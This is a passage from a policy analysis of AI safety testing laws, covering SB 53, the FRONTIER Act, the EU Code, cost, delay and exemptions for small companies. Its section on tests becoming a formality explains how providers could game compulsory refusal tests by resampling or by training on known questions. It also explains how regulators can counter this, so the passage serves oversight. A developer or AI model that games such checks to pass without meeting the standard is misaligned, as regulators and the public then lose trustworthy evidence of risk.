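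Voluntary schemes also have gaps in coverage. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, or that the review may be too short. A company with an unusually dangerous model has the strongest reason to decline.

A law could also guarantee outside testers 20 business days, instead of the four that SecureBio got with Astra. This would help even at companies that already welcome them.

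### Whether disclosure laws have changed practice

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is little evidence yet of what it has changed. CSIS finds that the state laws that passed largely mirror what the industry was already doing. Several companies had published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so a framework published in 2026 is weak evidence that the law worked.

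Companies that disclosed little before the law would be more informative. If the four that did not report substantive dangerous-capability tests in 2025 now do so, and similar companies that the law does not cover do not, the law is a plausible cause. CSIS compares the texts of laws and does not attempt this analysis.

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Scott Singer and colleagues defend disclosure as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may lock in tests that do not work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies choose their methods but makes them disclose evidence about risks, and it gives the government a role in checking their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

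A disclosure law only works if somebody checks what companies disclose. The report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until then, the public mainly learns what companies say about themselves, which was the Future of Life Institute's complaint about model cards.

A duty to disclose can also discourage testing. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that developers would rather not discover problems they cannot fix, and a duty to publish the results gives them more reason to avoid finding them. A law could counter this by listing the risks that every developer must test for, as the EU's Code does for its signatories, while letting developers choose how to test.

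### Cost and delay

Opponents of compulsory tests worry about their cost. The computing is often cheap. Based on the figures for AISI's hardened cyber range, 12 typical runs by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. Building the range, employing people who understand the results and keeping a finished model off the market cost far more. Liu accepts that adding an assessor to the federal process would take time and money, but argues that this is manageable because the research centres already have the contracts, staff and facilities.

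Delay matters if competitors do not have to wait. AISI found that downloadable models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models after four to seven months. A 30-day review would use up about a seventh to a quarter of that lead if competitors kept working at the same speed, and less if the developer ran it alongside its own tests, as Kestrel did with its outside evaluators.

Trusted partners could also use those 30 days to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the model, but only if the partners had access to it. Under the June order, partners get access only after the government's 30 days, so the review does not give companies outside government this advantage.

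Under a voluntary review, a company that waits to be reviewed before release can lose sales to one that doesn't. A compulsory review would at least apply to every developer in the class. One country's law doesn't solve this problem internationally, although the EU's rules also reach foreign developers because they cover any model on its market. The White House's vetting would cover only leading American products and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

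### Small companies

Start-ups have a different complaint. Engine, an organisation that represents them, reports in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) that states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. A small company may have to pay a lawyer to find out which of the resulting laws apply to it.

That figure covers bills of every kind, however, and the laws on frontier models largely exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with both a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue of at least $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to retain a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes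 Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that it focuses on a "handful of companies".

These thresholds protect small companies, but they can also exempt a dangerous model. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI had listed only three models above 10^26 operations. The true number may be higher, because outsiders often have to estimate it. China's DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, not counting much of the work that led to it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as those the bill covered.

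A regulator with the power to add individual models could reduce this problem. The EU's AI Office can add models that fall below its threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers, subject to legislators' approval, but they dropped the idea.

This would also be fairer to small companies than lowering the threshold for everyone. The regulator could require tests when there was evidence that a particular model was dangerous, without requiring them of other start-ups. But the regulator would first need to know about the model, and a small developer with no reporting duty may not report it.

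### Tests that become a formality

Providers can also work to pass a compulsory test without meeting the standard it is meant to check. Under China's published pass marks, a service must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. A service that refuses only 93% would still pass about one time in ten on a random sample of 300 questions. If its provider could draw ten samples and submit the best, it would pass about two times in three. The provider could also train the service on the provider's own question bank until it refused those questions but few of the others that it should refuse.

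Regulators can make this harder by choosing the sample themselves, recording every attempt and replacing the questions. They can also keep the test secret, as the American government does with its benchmark of hacking ability. Secrecy prevents developers from training models on the questions, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. The test could stay secret without depending on one agency's judgement if qualified assessors outside the agency could see the questions, as Liu proposes.

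Another answer is to leave tests out of the law, an approach for which Fathom (2026) praised the FRONTIER Act. According to Fathom, several licensed verifiers would compete under the bill and improve their methods, and the government could withdraw a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate.

Competition between verifiers could also make the tests easier to pass, because developers would hire their own verifiers. A company in a hurry might look for one that asks fewer questions, although the risk of a large fine might lead other companies to prefer a strict one that finds problems early. The threat of losing their licences would discourage verifiers from being lax only if the government could recognise poor work before an accident exposed it. It could, for example, give several verifiers the same model with planted faults, as researchers do in auditing games, and compare what they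 find.

Semafor's analysis raises a more basic objection, that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. It compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test as a guarantee of safety, but a weaker argument against requiring developers to run tests and report the results, since that is one way to learn about failures before they hurt anyone.

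A law also has to specify what happens when a test reveals a weakness. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make a company repair a weakness early, before a catastrophe is imminent. If Kestrel's verifier found that the company's filter missed one kind of attack, for instance, an official could set a deadline for the repair and require a new test before Kestrel gave the model to more customers.
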